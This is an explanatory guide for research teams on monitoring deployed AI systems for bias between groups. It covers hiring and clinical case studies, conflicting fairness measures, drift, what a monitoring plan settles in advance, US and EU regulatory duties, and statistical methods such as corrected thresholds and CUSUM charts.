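# Monitoring deployed AI systems for bias: plans, methods and limits for research teams

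## What bias monitoring is and why one test before launch is not enough

Bias monitoring means repeatedly measuring, while an artificial intelligence (AI) system is in use, whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. Some developers test for this before launch, but the result may not hold for the people the system is later used on, or may hold for only a year.

The hiring company pymetrics, for example, used models that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. Before release, it checked each model against the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which required the lowest-passing group's pass rate to exceed 80% of the highest-passing group's. It ran the check on a held-out set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with the protected groups in equal proportion, and did not release models that failed. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*,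 a 2021 study that pymetrics funded, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected the source code and found that the software did what the company claimed.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined records of about 4.2 million real job applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule. But the guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) failed the rule, even after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed.

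It is unclear why the models passed one check and failed the other. The real applicants for a given job may differ from a balanced sample of past players. The cut-offs also differed. The company tested at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores, while Bommasani and colleagues counted anyone scoring above 0.5 as recommended. The four years of data are pooled, so they don't show whether the gaps existed at launch or appeared later.

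A trial at the MD Anderson cancer center in Texas gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. George, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, built a model to predict which cancer patients would visit an emergency department within 30 days. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who did visit above a random patient who did not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On test data the AUC was 0.79 for both men and women. Over 77 days of live data it was 0.78 for men and 0.74 for women, and for Hispanic patients it fell from 0.81 to 0.71. George and colleagues called the model equitable and stable, but "stable" seems generous, because the drop for Hispanic patients was right at their own limit of 0.10 and the ranges of uncertainty around the two values do not overlap. Staff never saw the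 outputs, so no patient's care depended on them.

### The basic terms

A deployed system is an AI system whose outputs already affect real people or real research data, including in a pilot or trial. The MD Anderson model was not yet deployed in this sense because it was running silently. A research team is a clinical, academic or public-sector group that runs, trials or studies an AI system, or uses one as a tool in a study.

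A gap is the difference between two groups on one measure, such as the share of true cases the system finds. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, when the team has reason to think that difference is unjustified. Deciding whether a gap reflects bias therefore takes judgment. For example, a breast cancer model that flags more women than men has a large gap and probably no bias. A system with no gap may still be biased. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately record an unequal world.

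Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. Fairness drift is a change in the performance gap between groups, which occurs when performance drifts by different amounts for different groups.

### Four measures that can disagree

A hypothetical hospital model puts each patient's risk of an emergency visit in the next month at either 60% or 10%, and nurses phone everyone at 60%. Here are invented results for 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

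| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, visited (true positives, TP) | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged, did not visit (false positives, FP) | 160 | 80 |
| Not flagged, visited (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged, did not visit (true negatives, TN) | 540 | 720 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

- Selection rate = (TP + FP) / everyone in the group. Group A: 400/1,000, or 40%. Group B: 200/1,000, or 20%.
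- Sensitivity, the share of true cases found = TP / (TP + FN). Group A: 240/300, or 80%. Group B: 120/200, or 60%.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). Group A: 160/700, or 23%. Group B: 80/800, or 10%.
- Calibration: among people with predicted risk r, the share who have the outcome should be r. At 60% predicted risk, group A's observed rate is 240/400 and group B's is 120/200, both 60%. At 10% predicted risk the observed rates are 60/600 and 80/800, both 10%.

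Whether the model is fair depends on the measure. It is fair by calibration, because a predicted risk means the same thing in both groups. It does worse for group B on sensitivity, missing 40% of the patients who needed a call, against 20% in group A. Group A has the higher false positive rate, so a larger share of its patients who did not need a call get one. Which group the selection rate favors depends on whether a call is a benefit or a nuisance. A team can compute the selection rate from group labels alone (records of who belongs to which group), but the other three measures also need outcome labels (records of what turned out to be true). For a 30-day prediction, those arrive at least a month later.

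The disagreement does not come from a badly built model. Visits are more common in group A (30%) than in group B (20%), and some algebra follows from that. Write b for a group's underlying rate. Then:

selection rate = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × false positive rate

If two groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate but different values of b, their selection rates must differ, even if the model predicts perfectly. The only exception is a model whose sensitivity equals its false positive rate, which means its flags carry no information.

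Giving up on equal selection rates does not end the conflict. Let p be the share of flagged people who turn out to be true cases, 60% in both groups here. Counting false positives in terms of true ones gives:

false positive rate = sensitivity × b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p

If two groups have the same p and sensitivity but different b, their false positive rates must differ, unless the flags are never wrong. In the hospital example, calibration forces p to be equal. It doesn't when a score has many levels, because p above the cut-off can then differ between groups even if the score is well calibrated for both.

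In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a model for emergency department patients was generally well calibrated in every racial group, yet its sensitivity was 0.65 for White patients, 0.54 for Black patients and 0.49 for Hispanic patients. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, clinical work mostly needs equal sensitivity ("equal opportunity"), or equal sensitivity together with equal false positive rates ("equalised odds"), and the choice of measure is a policy decision because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. A team makes that choice in its monitoring plan, which it writes before the model is used.

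### How a gap changes after launch

Sometimes bias grows because the model is used on different people. Suppose the hospital opens a second clinic where group B patients' medical records contain little information, so the model finds only 40% of the true cases among them. If the new clinic adds as many group B cases as the old one had, sensitivity for group B drops from 60% to 50%, and the gap with group A widens from 20 percentage points to 30. This happens even though the model is unchanged and works as well as before for the old clinic's patients. *Bias in medical AI* describes this as sample selection bias and notes that it can affect even models with regulatory approval. Its example is the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital warning software that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in real use.

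The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. Suppose visits in group B rise from 20% to 30%, while the records of visitors and non-visitors each look the same as before. The model now flags 180 of the 300 patients who visit and 70 of the 700 who don't, so sensitivity is still 60% and the false positive rate is still 10%. But 72% of flagged patients now visit, compared with the 60% the model predicted, and so do 16% of unflagged patients, compared with a predicted 10%. The model therefore understates group B's risk. Because group B's selection rate has also risen to 25%, a team watching only selection rates would see a shrinking gap and could mistake it for an improvement. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that under this kind of shift, some fairness criteria still hold for an unchanged model while others can drift.

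*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern, in the opposite direction, in a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than five million people. From 2016 to 2021, the share of veterans who went to hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among veterans whom the score marked as high-risk, that share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while sensitivity barely changed. Several inputs, such as office visits and telehealth use, also shifted, mostly during the pandemic, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift. These figures cover all veterans together, so they establish drift but not whether fairness also drifted.

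Updating a model can also change how well it works for different groups. The hospital admissions study compared two versions of its model, one with race among the inputs and one without. Overall accuracy was the same to four decimal places (0.7675), but sensitivity was lower in the version with race, at 0.432 rather than 0.535 for Black patients and 0.389 rather than 0.489 for Hispanic patients. The study did not test a live update, but a team that replaced one version with the other and checked only overall accuracy would have missed the difference. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, an 11-year study of veterans' surgery, updating narrowed some gaps and widened others. Teams also may not control when updates happen. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a summary of government workshops for the US standards institute NIST, reports that participants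 complained of having to keep up with rapid releases from vendors.

Finally, staff may use the same outputs differently. With the figures in the original table, if nurses act on 90% of the flags in group A but only 70% of those in group B, perhaps because group B's phone numbers are more often out of date, then 72% of true cases in group A get a call, compared with 42% in group B. The model's 20-point gap between the groups grows to 30 points in the service. Clients of pymetrics also used its scores in different ways, some with two tiers of recommendation and others with three or five. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, likewise distinguishes testing a hiring tool from testing the outcomes of the process around it.

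Staff actions also affect the data. George and colleagues expected that once clinicians saw the predictions, good care would prevent some of the predicted visits, so measures such as AUC would no longer be enough on their own. This can also distort the measured gaps between groups. If nurses help group A more effectively, more of group A's correct flags are recorded as false positives, and the model appears to get worse for the group that received better care.

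### Tests, monitoring and audits

A test before launch estimates gaps on data the developer already has. It takes fewer resources than discovering those gaps later, and it can stop a bad model from reaching anyone. But it cannot cover what the previous section describes. Rao and colleagues add that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that many AI systems give varying outputs for the same input, so a single run samples only part of what the system does.

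Continuing monitoring repeatedly measures the same gaps among the people the system actually serves and compares them with a baseline, the gap at or before launch. Rao and colleagues define monitoring more broadly, as any type of measurement after deployment, "potentially 'continuous'". That would include a one-off check, but for bias the repetition matters. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) makes this point formally by treating fairness as a property of a sequence of decisions, whose future inputs can change through outside events or the system's own past decisions. Its monitor updates its estimate as outcomes come in.

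An audit is an examination at one point in time, often by outsiders. Its strength is independence, but it covers only what is in its scope. Wilson and colleagues examined only pymetrics' claims about testing before launch, not its claim that it also kept testing on real applicants afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues did examine real applicants and found problems, but their paper came out more than three years after the last application in their data. An audit can catch what a team's own monitoring overlooks, such as the per-job failures that the pooled figures hid, but it is a poor way to detect problems promptly. *KAISEN (2026)*, a paper on auditing clinical risk models, observes that most of the audit literature looks at a fixed point in time, while fairness can degrade after launch even as overall performance appears stable.

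### Three situations of research teams

How much bias monitoring a research team can do depends on its relationship to the AI system. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for research ethics boards, distinguishes studies in which AI is the intervention, a tool for administering the study, or the subject of the research.

When the AI is the intervention, as in a trial of a diagnostic model, the team is best placed to monitor it because it decides who sees the outputs, usually collects outcomes already, and can pause the trial. Under the framework, reviewers should ask whether the model is "locked" or keeps learning from new data, which measures will track its performance over time, and what change would trigger a fresh review. The framework also warns about the staff problem described earlier, in which clinicians defer to the outputs or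 lose their own skills.

A team may instead use AI to run the study, for example to find eligible participants, transcribe interviews or analyze data. Bias here damages the research itself. If a recruitment tool overlooks older patients, they never enter the trial or its records, so the team can't use those records to calculate the tool's sensitivity. A transcription tool that garbles one accent produces worse data for people with that accent. According to the framework, such uses could fall outside an ethics board's remit, so the team may be the only one checking for bias.

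A team may also study a system that belongs to somebody else, as Bommasani and colleagues did with pymetrics. They could not change the models, and their access to the data ended at the end of 2025. Their agreement barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research, but they had to work with the records the company held, and about 60% of applicants had no race on file.

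## What a monitoring plan settles in advance

A monitoring plan is a document, written before a system is in use, that specifies which groups the team will compare, how it will compare them, and what it will do if a gap grows too large. Writing it early matters because almost any of these choices can determine whether the same data appear to show a problem. The hospital model from the previous section, which flags patients for a phone call from a nurse, illustrates this, again with invented figures.

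### Groups and measures

Suppose the model finds 160 of 200 true cases among patients under 65, 78 of 100 among those aged 65 to 79, and 20 of 40 among those aged 80 and over. If the team splits its patients at 65, the sensitivities are 80% and 70%, a gap of 10 percentage points. If it splits them at 80, they are 79% and 50%, a gap of 29 points. With a limit of 15 points, only the split at 80 raises an alert, so a team that picks the split after seeing the numbers can choose whether there is an alert.

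The usual categories may also miss people at risk. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 66 defined groups by demographic traits, mostly sex, race or ethnicity, and age, while only 14 used socioeconomic traits such as insurance and 10 used clinical ones. They then asked 28 people connected with three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system, including patients, clinicians and developers, which groups might be harmed. These people named 11 groups, most of them socioeconomic or clinical. Their answers are informed concerns from one institution, not measured gaps, but a team can ask the same question before launch with little effort. Teams also need to define familiar categories precisely. An earlier review that Mahamadou and colleagues cite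 found 14 different racial classifications in 60 papers, none of which matched US census standards.

Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 intersections, many of them nearly empty. A plan can name two or three to monitor and give a reason for each, or borrow a legal list, such as the combinations of sex and ethnicity in New York City's audit law for hiring tools. If the team chooses after seeing the data, the worst result among the 40 will look alarming partly by chance, and a team that would prefer to find no bias can leave out the intersection that matters.

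The team should choose its measures in advance too. The hospital model's calibration is the same for groups A and B but its sensitivity is not, so a team that picks its measure afterwards can truthfully report equal calibration and never mention the missed patients. The plan should also fix the cut-off, the period in which an outcome counts, and whether to express a gap as a difference or a ratio, because a false positive rate of 4% is only two percentage points higher than one of 2% but is also double it.

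NIST's *Measure*, part of a voluntary US playbook for managing AI risks, suggests recording which measures a team considered but did not use, and which risks it will not measure and why. This record makes it harder for the team to drop a measure without anyone noticing.

### Baseline and alert threshold

A team can take its baseline from test data or from a silent run on live patients, and the two may differ. In the MD Anderson trial, a gap between men and women appeared only in the live data. A later gap of the same size would count as new if the baseline came from the test data, but not if it came from the silent run.

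A moving baseline can hide a steadily growing gap. Suppose the gap is 5 points at launch and grows by 2 points every quarter, and the team acts on any rise of more than 5 points. If it compares each quarter with the launch, it acts after three quarters. If it compares each quarter with the one before, it never acts, and the gap reaches 21 points after two years.

Even with a fixed baseline, any bias present at launch counts as normal. A plan therefore needs a limit on the size of the gap between groups as well as on its growth.

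The alert threshold is perhaps the easiest item to reinterpret once the results are in. The MD Anderson researchers called their model stable after a drop right at their own limit of 0.10. Writing "0.10 or more" or "more than 0.10" into the plan would have settled whether that drop counted as an alert.

No general rule sets how large a gap is too large. The four-fifths rule is a convention for US hiring, and there is no reason to assume it suits missed diagnoses. NIST suggests that organizations define acceptable limits, including for how errors are distributed, but gives no figures. One way to choose a limit is to count the patients it would affect. If group B has 1,000 true cases a year, each percentage point of sensitivity represents 10 patients. Allowing a 10-point gap therefore means accepting that the model will miss 100 more patients in group B each year than it would if it worked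 as well for them as for group A. Clinicians and patients can discuss whether that is tolerable before anyone knows the actual gap. Once they know it, there is pressure to set the limit just above it.

### Timing and minimum sample

For a 30-day prediction, outcomes for patients scored in January are not complete until early March. A team that measures in mid-February will count some patients as having no visit when their visit is still to come. If group B's records also reach the hospital more slowly, the model will seem to overestimate group B's risk when it doesn't.

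A monitoring plan sets dates for checking the data and names events that call for an extra check, such as a vendor's update or the opening of a new clinic. Without set dates, a team might check every week, and a gap that varies by chance would then probably cross the limit at some point. A team hoping for good news could also put off checking until the gap has narrowed.

The team should set the minimum sample by counting only the people used to calculate the measure, which for sensitivity means true cases. If 20% of the 50 patients in group B have a visit, the group includes about 10 true cases, and missing one more of them lowers sensitivity by about 10 points. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the gap the team wants to detect. If the team doesn't set the minimum in advance, it can dismiss a bad result by saying the group was too small, even if it would have accepted a good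 result from the same group.

The plan also needs a rule for groups with too little data. The team could pool two quarters, merge the group with another named in advance, or have a clinician read the missed cases. Until there is enough data, the team should record the result as "too few to tell" rather than "no gap".

### Who acts, and how

A monitoring plan should name someone to receive alerts and give them the authority to switch the system off. If the team chooses that person only after an alert arrives, whoever takes the job will already know the result and may have a trial or grant that depends on the system. NIST suggests involving internal experts who did not build the system. In a small team, that might mean one colleague from another project, plus a deputy to cover holidays.

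When the system comes from a vendor, the plan also has to divide the work. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, propose a table of who at the hospital and the vendor is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. They also propose tying each monitored indicator to an action fixed in advance. They describe both as conceptual templates, not validated instruments, so there is no evidence yet that they work better than something simpler.

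The actions themselves range from mild to drastic:

- Investigate: check for late outcomes, changes in record-keeping and a different mix of patients, and finish by a set date. Without a deadline, an investigation can last as long as the trial.
- Restrict: stop using the system at one clinic or for one purpose. Switching it off for group B alone could take away calls that those patients benefit from.
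- Pause: stop using the outputs and return to an alternative named in the plan, such as nurses deciding for themselves whom to phone.
- Correct: retrain the model, move a cut-off or restore an earlier version, then measure everything again, because a change that raises sensitivity may also raise false positives.
- Report: tell the ethics board, the vendor and, where appropriate, the people affected, by a set date.

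A team that chooses its response only after an alert can always justify the mildest one. Research teams also have a practical reason to decide early. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, for example, requires ethics approval before any change to how a study uses AI. US federal rules make an exception for immediate hazards to participants, but a growing gap may not qualify. If the ethics board has already approved a restriction as part of the protocol, the team can impose it on the day of the alert.

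### What ethics boards ask for

Guidance gives little of this detail. The MRCT Center's framework for ethics boards, written with WCG, a company that runs such boards, comes close to requiring a monitoring plan, though not one about bias. It calls for predefined thresholds for recognizing when an adaptive algorithm (one that keeps learning during the study) has changed. If the change alters the risk to participants, the board should review the study again. Boards should also agree with the researchers beforehand on a timeline for a new review, or for a return to an acceptable version of the model, if its performance changes.

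The framework treats fairness separately. Its questions cover whether the data represent the population concerned, whether the AI will affect vulnerable or underrepresented groups differently, and whether participants have the devices, internet access and skills they need. The question about different effects comes closest to addressing gaps between groups, but it covers only whether the researchers have identified and discussed such effects in the protocol, not whether they will measure them during the study. For systems still being validated, boards should also look for plans to deal with discrepancies and possible amplification of bias.

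A team could therefore answer every question well in its protocol and still set no limit on the gap between groups. The emphasis on adaptive algorithms is also a weakness, because a gap can grow while the model stays the same, as it did when the hypothetical hospital opened a second clinic. The team still has to choose the groups, the fairness measures, the baseline, the size of gap that matters, the minimum sample size and the response to an alert.

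Some universities have turned this kind of advice into requirements. Since August 2025, the University of Washington has required an extra AI form for studies led by its medical school that involve its patients or their data. Its ethics board starts from an existing federal criterion, which calls for an adequate plan for monitoring data to keep participants safe. The board then checks whether the monitoring could detect harm from errors, biases or unexpected behavior. It reviews one stage of development at a time, so a team moving from silent testing to live use must apply again, which is a good time to set the baseline.

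Michigan added questions about AI to its application form in May 2026. Protocols there should cover, where relevant, monitoring for drift, handling errors, and whether the system may perform differently across populations. The University of Pennsylvania's *Responsibilities of Researchers Using AI Technology* (2026), a one-page guide, tells researchers to use ongoing monitoring but gives no measures, limits or intervals.

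The MRCT Center's questions are voluntary guidance. But once a US ethics board approves a protocol, the team has to follow it, including any monitoring plan it contains. This is the main way voluntary advice becomes a duty for a research team.

### Trial reports and medical devices

Clinical trials of AI have two checklists, both published in 2020. Researchers use SPIRIT-AI for the protocol, where they describe any plans to identify and analyze performance errors, and CONSORT-AI for the results, where they report what that analysis found. If they have no such analysis, they should explain why. A team can use these items to monitor bias by breaking the errors down by group, but neither item requires that. The checklists are not law, though a journal or funder may require them.

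The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes its guidance on AI devices mainly for manufacturers. One document covers "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future software changes in advance. According to Ardic and Dinc, such a plan sets out which parts of the model may change and how the manufacturer will test each kind of change. It also links updates to monitoring in real use and sets criteria for intervening when performance departs from expectations. A change plan follows similar logic to a bias monitoring plan but focuses on updates. A manufacturer that never changes its model doesn't need a change plan, although the model's performance gaps between groups can still drift.

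Another FDA document, on managing AI devices over their whole life, was still a draft in June 2025, when the MRCT Center referred boards to it. Such guidance is a recommendation, and manufacturers may satisfy the underlying law in other ways.

A research team can be in a position like a manufacturer's when it tests its own unapproved diagnostic software on patients. Under the MRCT Center's framework, the ethics board should then consider whether the trial needs an investigational device exemption, the FDA's route for testing unapproved devices on people.

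EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after they go on sale, and this duty does not depend on the newer AI Act. Ardic and Dinc add that the monitoring should be proportionate to the device's risk.

### The EU AI Act and its delay

The AI Act adds a monitoring duty for "providers" of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's current text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias, so the duty covers bias indirectly, but Article 72 itself does not mention groups, gaps or thresholds. Medical device makers can include the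 plan in the one they already have under device law.

More detail may come later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

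The amendment also postponed the core rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it seems to require little yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements a provider would check that system against do not apply yet.

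Systems in use before the new dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Organizations that use a high-risk system, called deployers in the Act, have lighter duties. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions, monitor the system's operation, keep logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and authorities of risks. None of these duties requires measuring gaps between groups, and a team that kept only six months of logs could not compare this year with last year. The amended Act lets deployers process sensitive data to look for bias under strict conditions, but does not require them to look for it. The deployer duties start on the same postponed dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

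A research team's role depends on what it does with the system. A provider can be a public body and can offer a system free of charge, so a university hospital that builds a high-risk model and puts it into routine care under its own name would probably be a provider. A hospital that runs a trial of a company's high-risk product would normally be a deployer. The Act exempts systems built and put into service, in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption covers a model that a team builds and uses only in its own study, but no longer applies once the model moves into ordinary care. A commercial product is not exempt merely because researchers are using it.

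The table sorts the duties by who has them.

| Who | Binding in late 2026 | Advice, or not yet in effect |
|---|---|---|
| US team running a study with people | Ethics approval where federal rules apply, and the approved protocol | Checklists for ethics boards, trial reports and risk management |
| US device manufacturer | FDA authorization for most such devices | FDA guidance on planned changes and monitoring |
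| EU device manufacturer | Surveillance after sale, under device law | AI Act requirements for high-risk devices, from August 2028 |
| EU organization using a high-risk system | Data protection law | AI Act duties of deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU team with a system built and used only for research | Ethics review and data protection law | None under the AI Act |

### Planned and exploratory analysis

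One reason to settle the whole plan in advance is that comparisons can look alarming by chance. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that do not differ, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A team that reported only the alarming comparison would be reporting bias that does not exist. Another reason is that people who built or paid for a system have an incentive to dwell on the comparisons that look fine. A limit agreed before launch is harder to argue away, and it lets the team act without first debating what counts as bias.

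But nobody can list every group at risk in advance. Mahamadou and colleagues quote a software engineer from an earlier study who expected to learn of unfairness after release, "if someone raises hell online". A team that looked only at its listed groups would have to ignore such a complaint from any other group. The Stanford interviews found 11 groups at risk across just three tools, and more would presumably emerge once the tools were in use.

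A plan can allow for both if it labels them. A planned analysis is one that the plan specified before the team saw the data, and its result triggers whatever response the plan sets. Everything else is exploratory. An exploratory result can start an inquiry, but before the team reports it as an established gap, it writes the comparison into the plan and repeats it on new patients. A log for the hospital model might look like this:

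| Date | Comparison of sensitivity | Label | Why the team looked | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Group A and group B | Planned | Quarterly check | 12-point gap, limit 10 | Investigate within 14 days |
| May 9 | Patients who need an interpreter and all others | Exploratory, largest gap of six comparisons | A nurse's complaint | 18-point gap, 22 true cases in the smaller group | Read the missed cases, add the comparison to the plan |
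| November 1 | The same, using only patients scored from July to September | Planned since May 15 | Quarterly check | 11-point gap, limit 10 | Investigate within 14 days |

The interpreter gap shrank from 18 points to 11 although nobody changed the model. This is not surprising, because the 18-point gap was the largest of six, and chance usually inflates the largest of several estimates. If the team had retrained the model in May, it might have credited the retraining with the whole improvement.

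The exploratory label limits only what the team can claim about the model, so the team can still act to protect patients before it confirms the gap in November. If missed calls could hurt people, nurses could start in May to phone every patient who needs an interpreter, with the ethics board's approval if the study requires it.

Readers can trust the labels "planned" and "exploratory" only if they can trust the dates on the plan. A team can file the plan with its ethics board or a public registry before launch, keep every old version, and note with each amendment whether it had already seen the relevant data. Its reports should give the result of every planned comparison, including those that found no gap, and the number of exploratory comparisons the team tried.

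## Statistical theory: telling a real gap from chance

Even a system that treats two groups alike will almost never produce identical figures for them in any month. A team therefore needs a way to tell real gaps from chance ones, and how well it can do so depends mostly on the size of the smaller group.

Suppose a university team uses AI to pre-screen 400 patients a month for a clinical trial, and a research nurse then reads the full records of the patients it selects. The smaller of two patient groups makes up 15% of the total, so the tool screens 60 people from that group and 340 from the larger one each month. In both groups 10% are truly eligible, or 6 people a month in the smaller group and 34 in the larger. The team tracks the gaps between the groups in selection rate and in sensitivity, which is the share of eligible patients whom the tool selects.

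### How many people a test needs

Before running a standard test comparing two rates, the team sets two probabilities. The first is the chance of a false alert when the true rates are equal, for example 5%. The second is the power, the chance of an alert when a real gap of a stated size exists, usually 80%. A two-sided test covers gaps in either direction.

Let p₁ be the rate in the larger group, p₂ the rate in the smaller group and p̄ the rate in both together. Let k be the number of people in the larger group for each person in the smaller one, here 340/60 = 5.67. The team then needs this many people from the smaller group:

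n = [1.96 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1 + 1/k)) + 0.842 × √(p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.842 to the 80%. The first square root measures how much the estimated gap varies by chance if there is no real gap, and the second measures this if there is one.

| Step | Selection rates of 30% and 20% | Sensitivities of 80% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| p̄ = 0.85 × p₁ + 0.15 × p₂ | 0.285 | 0.785 |
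| First term in the brackets | 0.960 | 0.873 |
| Second term in the brackets | 0.374 | 0.411 |
| Sum of the terms, squared | 1.778 | 1.649 |
| Divided by 0.10² | 178 people | 165 eligible people |
| Smaller group's monthly supply | 60 | 6 |
| Time needed | 3 months | 27.5 months |

The two gaps are the same size, and detecting each one requires about the same number of people. But only one patient in ten counts towards sensitivity, which shows whether eligible patients are losing their chance to join the trial. Detecting a gap in sensitivity therefore takes more than two years, and the trial may have finished recruiting by then.

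More data from the larger group would hardly help. Even with an unlimited supply, the team would need 137 eligible people from the smaller group, which would take almost 23 months. A second hospital with the same mix of patients would halve the wait.

The size of the gap has the largest effect on how many people the team needs, because it enters the formula squared. To detect a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 60%, the team needs 45 eligible people from the smaller group, which takes seven and a half months. To detect a difference between 80% and 75%, it needs 628, which takes almost nine years. The team therefore can't promise to detect a 5-point gap in sensitivity at this site.

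All of these figures are a little optimistic. The formula treats the patients as independent, but a tool that screens the same 400 people every month doesn't supply 400 new independent observations each time. The formula also assumes that the team knows which rejected patients were eligible.

### What repeated checks do to false alarms

The calculation above is for a single test. Testing every month inflates false alarms in the same way as comparing many groups at once. If there is no real gap and the team runs a fresh 5% test on each month's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

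1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

So in about 46% of years, the team would raise an alert about a gap that doesn't exist.

Each month, some teams would instead retest all the data collected since launch. Successive tests then share most of their patients, so their false alarms overlap, and the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve tests is nearer 20%. That chance keeps growing as long as the team keeps testing. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a fair coin, that a standard error range with at least a 95% chance of being right at any given toss is certain to be wrong at some point in an endless run.

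Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, measured the problem on real records of credit defaults, US census responses and health insurance. They trained models that had a gap in sensitivity, then fed the results to several tests bit by bit, as a monitoring team would receive them. One was a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is as large as the observed one. When they applied it to batch after batch without changing the threshold, its false alarm rate was far higher than stated. It occasionally found a real gap sooner than their proposed method, but only at settings where its false alarm rate was above 50%.

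### Corrected thresholds

The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. If the team plans m tests and wants a total false alarm rate of α, it runs each test at:

α / m

For twelve monthly tests, the threshold for each test is 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm to at most 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, even if the tests aren't independent.

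The correction reduces each test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap. If a monthly test includes 60 people from the smaller group, its chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 30% and 20% falls from 34% to 8% after the correction. Twelve corrected monthly tests would have a 62% chance of detecting the gap at least once, whereas one test of the whole year's data would have a chance of more than 99.9%.

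Testing less often on larger batches gets most of both advantages. With four quarterly tests, each at the 1.25% significance level, the team has a 61% chance of detecting the gap in the first quarter and a 98% chance within the year. For a small team, this method probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any in this section, since it needs only an ordinary test run on a fixed schedule.

Dividing by m requires knowing m, and a system may stay in use indefinitely. The team can then give each look a smaller share of the 5% than the one before. In the corrected version of their permutation test, Chugg and colleagues ran the jth look at:

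α / 2ʲ

The shares are 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, and they never add up to more than 5%. They shrink so quickly that by the twelfth month, the team would need a result that chance produces about once in 82,000 tests. In the experiments, the corrected test was slower to find real gaps than the betting method described below. Henzinger and colleagues use a gentler schedule that gives look j a share of 6α/(π²j²), which also adds up to α. Its twelfth look requires a result that chance produces about once in 4,700 tests.

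### The CUSUM chart

A corrected test still judges each month alone, so it can miss a gap that is slightly too large every month. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up the small excesses. The team chooses a tolerated gap, a slack that allows for small fluctuations, and an alert level h. After each month it calculates:

score = the larger of 0 and (last month's score + this month's gap − tolerated gap − slack)

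It raises an alert when the score passes h. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of good results can't offset later bad ones and hide a problem.

Suppose the team tolerates a 10-point gap in selection rate, with a slack of 1 point and an alert level of 10.

| Month | Gap, in points | Gap minus 11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | −3 | 0 |
| February | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| March | 9 | −2 | 1 |
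| April | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| May | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| June | 13 | 2 | 11, alert |

No single month's data would have shown that the gap exceeded 10 points, because with so few patients that would take an observed gap of about 21 points.

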